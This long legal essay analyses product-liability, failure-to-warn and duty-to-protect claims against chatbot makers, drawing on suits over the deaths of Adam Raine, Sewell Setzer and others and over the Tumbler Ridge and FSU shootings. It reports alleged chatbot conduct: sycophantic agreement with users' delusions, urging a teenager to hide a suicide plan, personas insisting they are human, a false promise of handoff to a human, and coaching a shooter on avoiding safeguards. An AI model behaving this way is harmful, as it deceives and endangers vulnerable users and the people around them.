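A word count like the Raines' 213 needs much less support. Under Rule 1006, a party in federal court can use a summary or calculation to prove the content of records too long to examine conveniently at trial, if it makes the originals available to the other side. OpenAI could rerun the Raines' search in minutes, but the Raines could not check OpenAI's count of more than 100 without knowing which replies the company had treated as directing Adam to seek help.

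## Whether a chatbot is a product and how a transcript can show a design defect

Strict liability applies only to products, so a company can defeat a strict liability claim by showing that its chatbot is not a product, even if it doesn't dispute the transcript. OpenAI is making this argument about ChatGPT in three suits over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the judge agrees, the plaintiffs can still sue for negligence, which is harder to prove.

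### Product, service or body of ideas

ChatGPT looks like a service in some respects. Users don't own it but send text to OpenAI's computers, often for a monthly fee, and OpenAI can change the model overnight. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). American courts generally hold service providers, such as doctors and lawyers, liable only for carelessness, because their work depends on judgement about each client and nobody can promise a good outcome.

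The comparison with a doctor is weak, however, because OpenAI trains one model and supplies it to hundreds of millions of people. Judges developed strict liability for mass-produced goods because an injured buyer can rarely prove what went wrong in the factory, and because the maker is best placed to reduce the danger and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. These reasons apply at least as well to chatbots as to physical products such as lawnmowers.

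In Gavalas, Google makes a different argument. It contends that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Gemini does write something new for each user, but a company can still design a product whose output varies, as the maker of a slot machine designs its odds.

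Character Technologies raised the most difficult objection, arguing that Character.AI is a service, that its content is intangible and that any harm came through speech, according to George Mason University's slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a federal appeals court rejected a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons had led to her son's suicide, declining to extend strict liability to words or pictures. The same court ruled similarly in *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a case about video games, films and websites that had allegedly led a boy to shoot his schoolmates.

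In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Character.AI is a product so far as Megan Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about content concerned her son's sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Her design complaints were that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

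Conway had little authority to rely on. She cited a Florida trial court's ruling that the Lyft app was a product. The plaintiff in that case had been hit by a Lyft driver, allegedly while the app distracted him. That case was easier than Garcia's because the app could have distracted the driver regardless of what words it displayed. Conway also cited a recommendation in a case against Grindr, but the parties ended that case before any judge adopted the recommendation.

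The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is too broad, since Conway's holding covers only some complaints about one app. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) more accurately describes the ruling as a rejection of the argument that software can never be a product. The case settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

Judges in California do not have to follow Conway, and they have disagreed about whether product liability law covers social media. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated social media cases in the state's courts, rejected the strict product liability claims but let negligence claims go forward. A federal court in California ruled the same year that some functions of the platforms were similar enough to tangible goods to support product claims. In the coordinated San Francisco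 cases, OpenAI can rely on Kuhl's ruling against the strict liability claims, but it would still face the negligence claims.

### The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

The European Union has answered the question in its new Product Liability Directive, which defines software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a remote server. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier versions of a chatbot remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update may count as a new product.

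Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The harm can include medically recognised damage to psychological health. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose its evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect if the claimant has shown that it is likely. A family in France could therefore use the conversations on a child's phone to request the server record, and might not have to explain how the model works.

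The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. A company could argue that a chatbot's reply is also information and therefore not a product. The better answer seems to be that the claim concerns the software that generated the reply, but the courts have not yet decided this.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would let people bring product liability claims under federal law when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. It would also classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

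PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, lists four grounds for suing a developer under the Act: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. A plaintiff would still have to prove causation. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, but in June BillTrack50 still listed the last action as the bill's referral to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

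### The two tests of a defective design

If a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff must show that its design was defective. American courts use two tests.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Foreseeable use includes some misuse. Jurors draw on their own experience and may consider how the company presented the product, so Character.AI's slogan "AI that feels alive" (quoted in the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*) could matter. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the product's safety.

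Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, the jury compares the dangers of the design with its advantages. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court listed five factors:

- how serious the danger is
- how likely it is to cause harm
- whether a safer design was feasible
- what the safer design would cost
- what drawbacks it would have for the product and its users

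Courts differ on how much a plaintiff has to prove about the safer design.

| Law | Test | Role of a safer design |
|---|---|---|
| California | Either test | Under risk-benefit, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Florida, after *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) | Mainly consumer expectations | The plaintiff may propose one but does not have to |
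| States that follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law | Risk-utility | The plaintiff must prove that a reasonable one existed |
| EU, new directive | Safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires | The claimant does not have to propose one |

A company's later improvements are often the best evidence that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI, for example, added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine's death. In federal court, Rule 407 bars plaintiffs from using such changes to prove a defect, though they may use them to prove feasibility if the company disputes it. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability. The Raines can therefore offer the parental controls as evidence of a defect, but Joel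 Gavalas probably cannot use Google's later changes to Gemini that way.

A design defect is present in every unit, so a chatbot's defect is a tendency of the model, and a terrible reply is one piece of evidence for it. A company might respond that the model was never supposed to reply like that. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) anticipates this argument in its amended complaint for Jacob Irwin, one of the November 2025 plaintiffs, which alleges that OpenAI's published "Model Specifications" were meant to prevent "the very harms at issue".

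That response is risky for OpenAI because it invites a comparison to a manufacturing defect. A unit has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory in a condition its maker did not intend, and the maker is liable without any weighing of risks and benefits. The analogy is imperfect because all users of GPT-4o had the same model, but it might still persuade a jury.

### The features that plaintiffs attack

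Plaintiffs in the San Francisco coordinated cases complain of a "sycophantic design", according to National Law Review. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to agree. The woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no", according to the complaint excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). A single refusal in her former boyfriend's chats would disprove such an absolute claim. The Tumbler Ridge families took a similar risk when they alleged, according to Michigan Public, that ChatGPT did not direct the shooter to real-world help. OpenAI's count of its referrals contradicts them.

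A transcript is better evidence of sycophancy if the chatbot questions a claim and then endorses it because the user insists. An expert could also rerun the conversation with the user's belief attributed to a stranger. If the model questions the stranger's belief but agrees with the user's, it is deferring to the user rather than evaluating the belief. A company can reduce sycophancy by rewarding models during training for keeping to a well-founded answer, and by testing for sycophancy before release. In April 2025, OpenAI showed that correction was feasible by withdrawing a GPT-4o update it considered too flattering. However, a more sceptical model will sometimes dismiss a true fear, such as a woman's fear that her former partner is stalking her.

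Garcia's complaint about human-like personas includes filler sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh", dots that imitate typing, and characters that insist they are real people. A saved transcript would preserve the filler and the false claims but not the dots. It would also lose the sound of a voice conversation, which matters in Gavalas. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports the family's allegations that Gemini's tone shifted after Jonathan began using its voice mode, Gemini Live, and that it took on a persona he "had never requested or initiated". Lawyers could check the second allegation by reading what came before the first romantic message, including any custom instructions and memories.

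A chatbot could state that it is software whenever a user asks, and drop its role when the user mentions suicide. Google would lose little by this, because few people use Gemini for role-play. Character.AI's users come for the characters, so the company could more plausibly object to constant reminders that they are software, but its objection to dropping the role in a crisis would be weak.

Persistent memory worries Garcia too, and her Senate testimony described a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In a transcript, a personal detail that the chatbot mentions before the user has typed it in that session is evidence of memory. If ChatGPT was the first to use "eudaimonia" in each of Mathias Habib's sessions, memory is a likely explanation, but if he typed the word first, his father's count is not evidence either way.

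A better design would keep minors' emotional disclosures for safety purposes but stop the model from using them to seem intimate. The more obvious safer design, switching memory off for minors or keeping emotional disclosures out of it, has a serious drawback, because a chatbot with no record of last week's talk of suicide will treat this week's as the first.

Many chatbot replies end with a question or an offer to do more, which is easy to find in a transcript. The most revealing examples come after the user has said goodnight. Server timestamps show how long a session lasted. But a crisis counsellor also asks questions and keeps people talking, so a lawyer has to look at what the chatbot asked. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT repeatedly asked whether he was "ready" during a four-hour exchange just before his death, according to McGuireWoods. If a chatbot suggested breaks and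 stopped making automatic offers, users would have little more to put up with than some extra typing. Since January 2026, California has required companies with companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

A hard stop would end the conversation, or at least the discussion of self-harm, when a user appears to be in danger. Bloomberg Government reported that the Raines allege OpenAI already blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm. Such blocking is good evidence that OpenAI can interrupt a reply, but weaker evidence that it can do so at the right moment, because software can recognise song lyrics more easily than suicidal intent.

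Shamblin's parents allege that a message about a "handoff to a human" appeared and that ChatGPT then continued the conversation. If the server record confirms this, the transcript would be unusually strong evidence of a defect, because the message would have offered a safeguard that did not exist.

Transcripts are least useful for showing weak age checks, because they do not include the sign-up process. Garcia alleged that Character.AI did not confirm ages and that its app was rated for children 12 and over until August 2024. Transcripts do record later clues to a user's age, such as mentions of homework, a teacher's name or a stated age. If sexual role-play continued after a user typed that he was 14, his stated age evidently did not change the chatbot's responses.

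Companies could check users' ages by asking for identity documents, or could estimate age from a user's face or conversation. Requiring documents excludes adults who have none and creates a store of sensitive data, while estimates are wrong for some people. A reasonable compromise is to estimate everyone's age and ask for documents only when the estimate is doubtful.

### A missing hard stop under both tests

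In one exchange, ChatGPT allegedly urged Adam Raine to keep his suicide plan hidden. His parents could argue that ChatGPT should have stopped discussing suicide and shown a crisis line whenever a message scored above 90 per cent for self-harm. By their figures, 23 of Adam's messages scored that high.

Under the consumer expectations test, the Raines could argue that parents who let a 16-year-old use ChatGPT for homework do not expect it to help him hide a suicide plan from them. OpenAI would probably respond that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model behaves over months of conversation, and ask the judge not to let the jury apply the test, citing *Soule*. That case concerned how parts of a car should behave in a particular collision, which only engineers could judge. The Raines have the better argument about the alleged exchange, because jurors know what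 nobody should write to a suicidal boy. OpenAI would have the better argument if the Raines asked jurors to decide from experience whether 90 per cent was the right threshold.

Under the consumer expectations test, a company could benefit in later cases from its product's bad reputation. Adam used ChatGPT before any family had sued OpenAI over a death, but someone who starts using it now may have read about dozens of suits and expect it to be less safe.

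The risk-benefit test requires numbers. The danger is death, and the likelihood is low for any one user but not across all of them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 in every million. Suppose a classifier detects 90 per cent of these users and wrongly stops 1 per cent of everyone else:

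- correct stops: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- wrong stops: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- share of stops that are correct: 1,350 / 11,335, or about 12 per cent

Almost nine in ten of the people the classifier stopped would have no such plan. They would include nurses, novelists and grieving people. If it wrongly stopped only 0.1 per cent of users without such a plan, about 57 per cent of the stops would be correct. Whether the safer design is feasible therefore depends heavily on the classifier's error rate, which OpenAI can measure but the Raines cannot.

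The Raines could accept the worse figure and still argue that wrongly ending a conversation delays a novelist by a few minutes, while failing to end one may lead to a death. That is persuasive about the novelist, but OpenAI has a stronger objection about the 1,350, because a person in crisis might take an abrupt ending as a rejection and not call anyone. A narrower design that refused to discuss methods or concealment but kept talking about getting help would avoid most of that objection, and it would have applied to the exchange about hiding the plan.

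It is uncertain which design would save more lives. Under *Barker*, that uncertainty hurts OpenAI, which must prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. It would instead hurt the Raines in a state where the plaintiff must prove a reasonable alternative design.

### The same sentences in a novel

If a novelist printed Sewell Setzer's last exchange with the Daenerys character word for word and a 14-year-old killed himself after reading it, the boy's parents would almost certainly lose a strict liability claim against the publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected such a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical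 tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be treated the same way.

According to Garcia's complaint, her son had told the character about his life for months before he asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the character's last message was its reply. Garcia can therefore argue that the defect was in a system that sent this reply to a 14-year-old in answer to that question, rather than in the words themselves. A novel contains the same words for every reader and cannot respond to any of them, so comparing the chatbot to a novel does not defeat her theory.

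A complaint about a missing age check is among the safest under Conway's ruling, because a lawyer can describe the defect without quoting any reply. Memory is nearly as easy to separate from content, and a hard stop depends more on what the user writes than on what the chatbot writes. Sycophancy, the main complaint against OpenAI, is the hardest to separate because it consists of agreement, which is part of what a reply expresses.

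A critic could go further and object that "design" is just another name for content, since all of these features did harm only through words. If the character had told Setzer to wake his mother, nobody would be suing over the age check. Conway's point that the design made the harmful conversations possible is also too broad, because a bookshop that sells a dark novel to a child makes the reading possible too. A lawyer could even call a publisher's editorial process defectively designed because it lacked a filter for stories about suicide. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope".

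Plaintiffs can reply that courts already separate design from content in social media cases. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a trial involving Meta and YouTube in which the judge repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects, and distinguished liability for content from liability for product design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* treats the March 2026 verdicts against Meta, one of them for $6 million, as a guide to a suit against OpenAI over the unauthorised practice of law. It says the legal setup is identical.

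"Identical" overstates the similarity between ChatGPT and an endless social media feed. The feed keeps people scrolling whatever their friends have posted, so a jury can judge it without judging the posts. ChatGPT writes the text itself, so jurors have to read that text to assess how well it writes.

A better reply is to ask what the plaintiff wants the company to change. The complaint is about design if the company could fix the problem without banning any idea, by changing who receives a reply, when the conversation stops or how the model responds to pressure. A complaint about sycophancy passes this test because the same tuning makes a model agree with a user about a recipe and about computer chips in someone's brain. A demand that no chatbot ever describe death as peaceful would fail because it would ban an idea, and the same objection would apply equally to the novel.

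This affects what lawyers should look for in a transcript. Another alarming quotation about the chips would add little to the design claim by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate. The estate would strengthen the claim more by showing that ChatGPT also praised his weak ideas on harmless subjects and gave way whenever he disagreed.

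## Failure to warn users and the duty to protect other people

Lawyers use the phrase "duty to warn" for two different claims. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI should have told everyone who used GPT-4o that they could become psychologically dependent on it. A notice on the screen might have met their demand, because their claim concerns a risk in the product. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI should have told the police about a particular user, so a notice to users would not have helped them. They also have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had a duty to protect people who never used ChatGPT.

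### What a failure-to-warn claim requires

Under California's standard jury instructions, a plaintiff suing in strict liability for failure to warn must prove, in substance, that:

1. the product had risks that the maker knew about, or could have known about from the scientific knowledge of the time
2. those risks were a substantial danger when people used or misused the product in a foreseeable way
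3. ordinary consumers would not have recognised them
4. the maker did not give an adequate warning
5. the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in causing the harm

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must also show that a reasonable company would have given the warning. A company sued in strict liability cannot defend its failure to warn by arguing that it reasonably thought the risk was too small to mention.

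A plaintiff claiming failure to warn has to identify a particular risk, which was one reason Judge Seeborg let the Soelberg estate's federal suit continue alongside the state case. According to the Daily Journal, he said the claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ for self-harm and harm to others. Evidence that OpenAI knew GPT-4o flattered its users would not by itself prove it knew that flattery could lead a man to kill his mother.

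Allan Brooks's complaint addresses which dangers ordinary users recognised. It alleges that he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes, had no reason to suspect it was dangerous, and did not know how OpenAI had changed its design by May 2025 (Tech Justice Law, 2025). The allegation about the changes helps Brooks because a maker can normally argue that a long-time user knew the product's hazards. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour but kept its name, Brooks's two good years with it gave him a reason to trust it.

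Failure to warn is easier to prove than a design defect in one respect, since the plaintiff need not show that a safer model was possible, and a warning costs almost nothing to add. But the plaintiff must prove that the maker knew or could have known of the danger, which a California design claim does not usually require, and that a warning would have changed what happened. The damages are the same under both claims because they compensate for the same death. A court order to change the company's practice would differ considerably between the two, since OpenAI could add a warning and leave its model as agreeable as before. Courts generally do not let a maker rely on a warning to excuse a danger it could reasonably have designed out.

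Chatbot companies can also warn people long after they sign up. Many states require makers to warn about some dangers they discover after a sale. Makers usually object that they cannot find the buyers, but OpenAI can show a message to every user. Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint in Doe's suit over her former boyfriend, notes that in August 2025 the company publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognising delusion and emotional dependency. After that, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about the risk. It might argue that the acknowledgement was itself a warning, but most casual ChatGPT users do not read the company's blog.

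### What the user saw, believed and would have done

A transcript shows the warnings that appeared inside the conversation, such as a referral to a crisis line, but not the small notice beneath the text box or the terms the user accepted at sign-up. The company would have to prove those with dated copies of its screens.

The user's questions are often the best evidence of what he believed. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Someone who kept asking whether he was deluded would probably have paid attention to a warning that the chatbot tends to agree with people.

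Proof of that kind matters in the San Francisco cases because California courts have not generally adopted the presumption that a user would have followed an adequate warning. Juries in many other states may presume this unless the maker shows otherwise. The Shamblins allege, according to McGuireWoods, that a warning would have made their son sceptical, prompted him to get help offline and prevented his death. Their lawyers could look in the transcripts for places where he doubted a reply, and OpenAI's lawyers for places where he changed the subject after ChatGPT suggested that he call someone.

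Some users would probably have ignored any notice. Doe's former boyfriend wrote to her that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" but now recognised his findings, after what he called thousands of hours of input. By his own account, he had kept going until the chatbot's replies supported him, so a line of small print would have been unlikely to sway him, though a warning at the start might have been more effective.

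### Disclaimers and crisis-line messages

An adequate warning must describe the danger that actually hurt the user, in terms he could understand. ChatGPT displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes, which prepares people for a wrong date in a history essay but not for a program that may agree with a delusion for three weeks. When Sewell Setzer was using Character.AI, the app reminded users that everything characters say is made up. That notice was closer to the point, but a 14-year-old can know that a character is fictional and still be in love with her, and the notice did not warn him that he could become dependent.

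The chatbot's messages can also contradict the disclaimer. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a case about an antibiotic, the California Supreme Court accepted that heavy promotion of a drug can cancel out its printed warnings. Megan Garcia's allegation that characters insisted they were real people supports a similar argument. The contradiction would be more direct than in *Stevens* because it would have appeared on the same screen as the disclaimer.

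In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and told users not to treat replies as their only source of truth. The terms may support a defence that Adam misused the product. They are poor warnings because few people read them and they set out users' obligations, with little about the possible effects of long conversations.

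OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help, reported by Bloomberg Law, is harder to dismiss, but a referral only directs someone to help with a danger he already feels. Even 100 referrals would not adequately warn him that the chatbot may be making that danger worse, which is the risk the Raines say OpenAI concealed.

The referrals help OpenAI more on the last element. If Adam did not act on 100 suggestions to seek help, a jury may doubt that one more notice would have saved him. His parents can reply that a referral has little effect when the chatbot then continues the conversation, and that they would have acted on a warning even if he had not.

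### Whether parents should get a warning

According to the commentary in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a seller may have to warn people other than the user if it should know that they are in a position to reduce the risk. Parents fit that description, and makers of toys and children's medicines already write warnings for them. Mathias Habib's family had never worried about his use of ChatGPT, which suggests that the danger was not obvious to parents.

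Unlike a child who has died, a parent can testify about what she would have done had she been warned. Jurors will sympathise, but they will also know that almost any bereaved parent would sincerely say she would have stepped in. Her behaviour at the time is better evidence. Garcia alleges that she took away her son's phone after trouble at school in the days before he died. This shows she was willing to restrict him, though he found the phone again.

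A California court might apply a more objective standard. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), which concerned warnings that reach a patient through a doctor, the state's Supreme Court asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done if the warning had been stronger. A judge who extended this test to parents would ask whether a prudent parent would have taken ChatGPT away from a depressed teenager. The answer would depend heavily on how strong a warning OpenAI was required to give.

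Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This disclosure is a start, but parents cannot tell from it whether a chatbot is unsuitable for their own child.

A general notice to all parents is a product warning, but a message telling one mother that her son is discussing suicide is closer to a call to the police and carries the same risks of false alarms and lost privacy. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 can send such an alert, but only if the teenager's account is linked to a parent's. This requirement protects children who would be in danger if their parents knew what they had written, but it also excludes many of the teenagers who hide the most from their parents.

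### The ordinary rule and the Tarasoff exception

In American law a person ordinarily has no duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn their potential victims. If a customer in a bar overhears a stranger planning a murder and does nothing, the victim's family generally cannot sue the customer. Courts make exceptions for a special relationship with either the dangerous person, such as a jailer's with a prisoner, or the potential victim, such as a school's with its pupils. Someone who helped create the danger also falls outside the rule and owes the ordinary duty to take reasonable care.

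The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

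California has since narrowed the rule by statute. A therapist is liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) is less favourable to the Tumbler Ridge families. The county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or the offender's mother, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

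### OpenAI's arguments and the plaintiffs' answers

Plaintiffs in three sets of cases blame OpenAI for harm a user did to someone else. The cases differ in what the company had allegedly noticed.

| | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge | Doe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had noticed a danger | Nobody at OpenAI, but the plaintiff says it should have | OpenAI's software and staff, June 2025 | OpenAI's software, August 2025; Doe, who wrote to the company in November |
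| Whether the user named a target | The user asked about a shooting at the university | OpenAI says more than 10,000 messages mention neither the school nor any plaintiff | Yes, Doe |
| What the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done | Built a product that alerts a human | Told the police | Closed the account and warned its targets |

In its December motion in the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, it said it lacks the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI was objecting both that it is not a therapist and that the shooter did not identify her victims.

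The comparison with a therapist helps OpenAI on the question of what it could be expected to know, because a therapist has met the patient, has training in judging danger, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. The families have the stronger argument about control, since OpenAI can cut off a user in seconds, as it did with the shooter's first account, while a therapist usually cannot stop an outpatient from doing anything. But OpenAI controlled only her access to ChatGPT, and she soon had a second account. According to Bond, the company said it did not learn of that account until after the shooting. If a jury believes this, the families' claim about the police depends mainly on what OpenAI knew in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

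The families need to distinguish *Thompson* on the question of identifiable victims. They could point out that the *Thompson* court was partly protecting the state's policy of releasing and rehabilitating offenders, and that OpenAI has no such public duty. They could also argue that a company can report one user to one police force without knowing who the potential victims are.

The families can better avoid both objections by arguing that OpenAI contributed to the danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that plaintiffs need a special relationship only when the defendant did not contribute to the danger. If ChatGPT advised the shooter on avoiding its safeguards, as the families allege, OpenAI arguably did contribute. The interpretation of the transcript therefore affects both whether OpenAI had a duty and whether it breached that duty. The 1,800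 refusals help OpenAI argue that it had no part in her plans.

Victims and relatives also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, according to Bot Mutiny. That claim does not require a special relationship, but it normally requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), plaintiffs who sued in September allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. Even if they prove this, deciding to stay silent does not ordinarily count as help, so they would still need to rely on what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter.

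OpenAI's position is stronger in the Florida State University case. According to Law360, the company denies that it could have foreseen the attack or had to warn anyone. *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is the complaint by the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men killed. It alleges that the conversations of the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people, and that OpenAI should have realised it. It does not allege that an employee read the conversations.

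The complaint lists questions about earlier school shootings, about publicity and, on the day of the attack, about what would happen if there were a shooting at the university. It also describes months of conversations about homework, exercise routines, dating and hairstyles. The list is alarming partly because a lawyer selected the questions and put them together. Still, the user asked the last question after discussing loneliness, suicide, guns and mass shootings with the same chatbot. Software that can recall a user's religious conversion, as ChatGPT allegedly did, should also be able to connect those subjects.

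That argument treats the failure as a flaw in the product. Joshi alleges that OpenAI did not build a chatbot that would alert a human to a specific plan for imminent harm. On this theory she may not need a special relationship. That would help her, because a Florida appeal court refused to adopt the Tarasoff rule even for psychiatrists in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). Florida's general test of duty is more favorable to her. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk must take precautions against it.

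According to CyberScoop, Joshi's suit also relies on OpenAI's founding premise as a nonprofit that its models needed strong guardrails to keep them from threatening humanity. This is decent evidence that OpenAI foresaw danger in general, but very weak evidence that it foresaw the danger from Ikner. The company has denied wrongdoing. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* quotes its spokesman as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. If that is right, it helps to show that OpenAI did not create the risk, but it does not answer the allegation that ChatGPT should have detected one.

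### OpenAI's request to move the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada

OpenAI's September 2026 motions in the Tumbler Ridge suits rely on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case when a court in another country is available and much better placed to hear it. The judge can rule on the motions without deciding whether OpenAI had a duty to anyone.

According to MLex, OpenAI argues that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. OpenAI also argues that the province's interest in the shooting "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based in California (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

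Three days after that report, the province filed its own suit in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes the province's claim for the cost of a new school and mental health care. Because the province chose California, OpenAI can no longer easily argue that the case belongs in British Columbia out of respect for the province. OpenAI can still make its argument about witnesses, but the employees who reviewed the account, and the executives who allegedly overruled them about calling the police, work for a company based in San Francisco. The province has also had trouble getting evidence at home. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI would not give the government the conversations.

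The families have a financial reason to keep their cases in California. British Columbia's wrongful death law has traditionally compensated relatives for lost income and services but not for grief, so the parents of a 12-year-old could recover very little there. This difference alone is unlikely to sway the judge, because the US Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that courts should ordinarily give little weight to the foreign law being less generous, and should defer less to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's. Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, the judge could apply British Columbia's law to the question of duty.

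### Doe's warning to OpenAI

Jane Doe says she warned OpenAI of the danger herself. According to Edelson, OpenAI closed her former boyfriend's account on 28 August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised for a mistake. On 13 November Doe wrote to the company, giving his name and email address. She called him her stalker and said he was using ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI replied, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling". She alleges that she heard nothing more, that he later threatened her life, and that police arrested him in January 2026.

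Her first claim is negligent entrustment, which courts developed for cases in which someone lends a car to a drunk driver or a gun to a violent person. She must show that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to a man it knew or should have known was likely to use it dangerously, and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. The theory suits her facts because it concerns OpenAI's own acts of restoring the man's account and continuing to serve him, so she can argue that she does not need a special relationship. It also requires much less of OpenAI than Tarasoff required of therapists, because OpenAI only had to stop serving one customer.

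OpenAI can object that entrustment concerns physical things and that ChatGPT is a service. It can also argue that what it knew in August did not match the harm, since a flag about weapons is not evidence that a user is harassing a former girlfriend. Around the end of that month, the user emailed the company a link to one of his reports on Doe, but the email was about his subscription, and whoever handled the billing complaint may never have opened the link. Doe's own message removed any doubt that OpenAI knew of the harassment, so her claim is much stronger for what happened after 13 November than for the months before.

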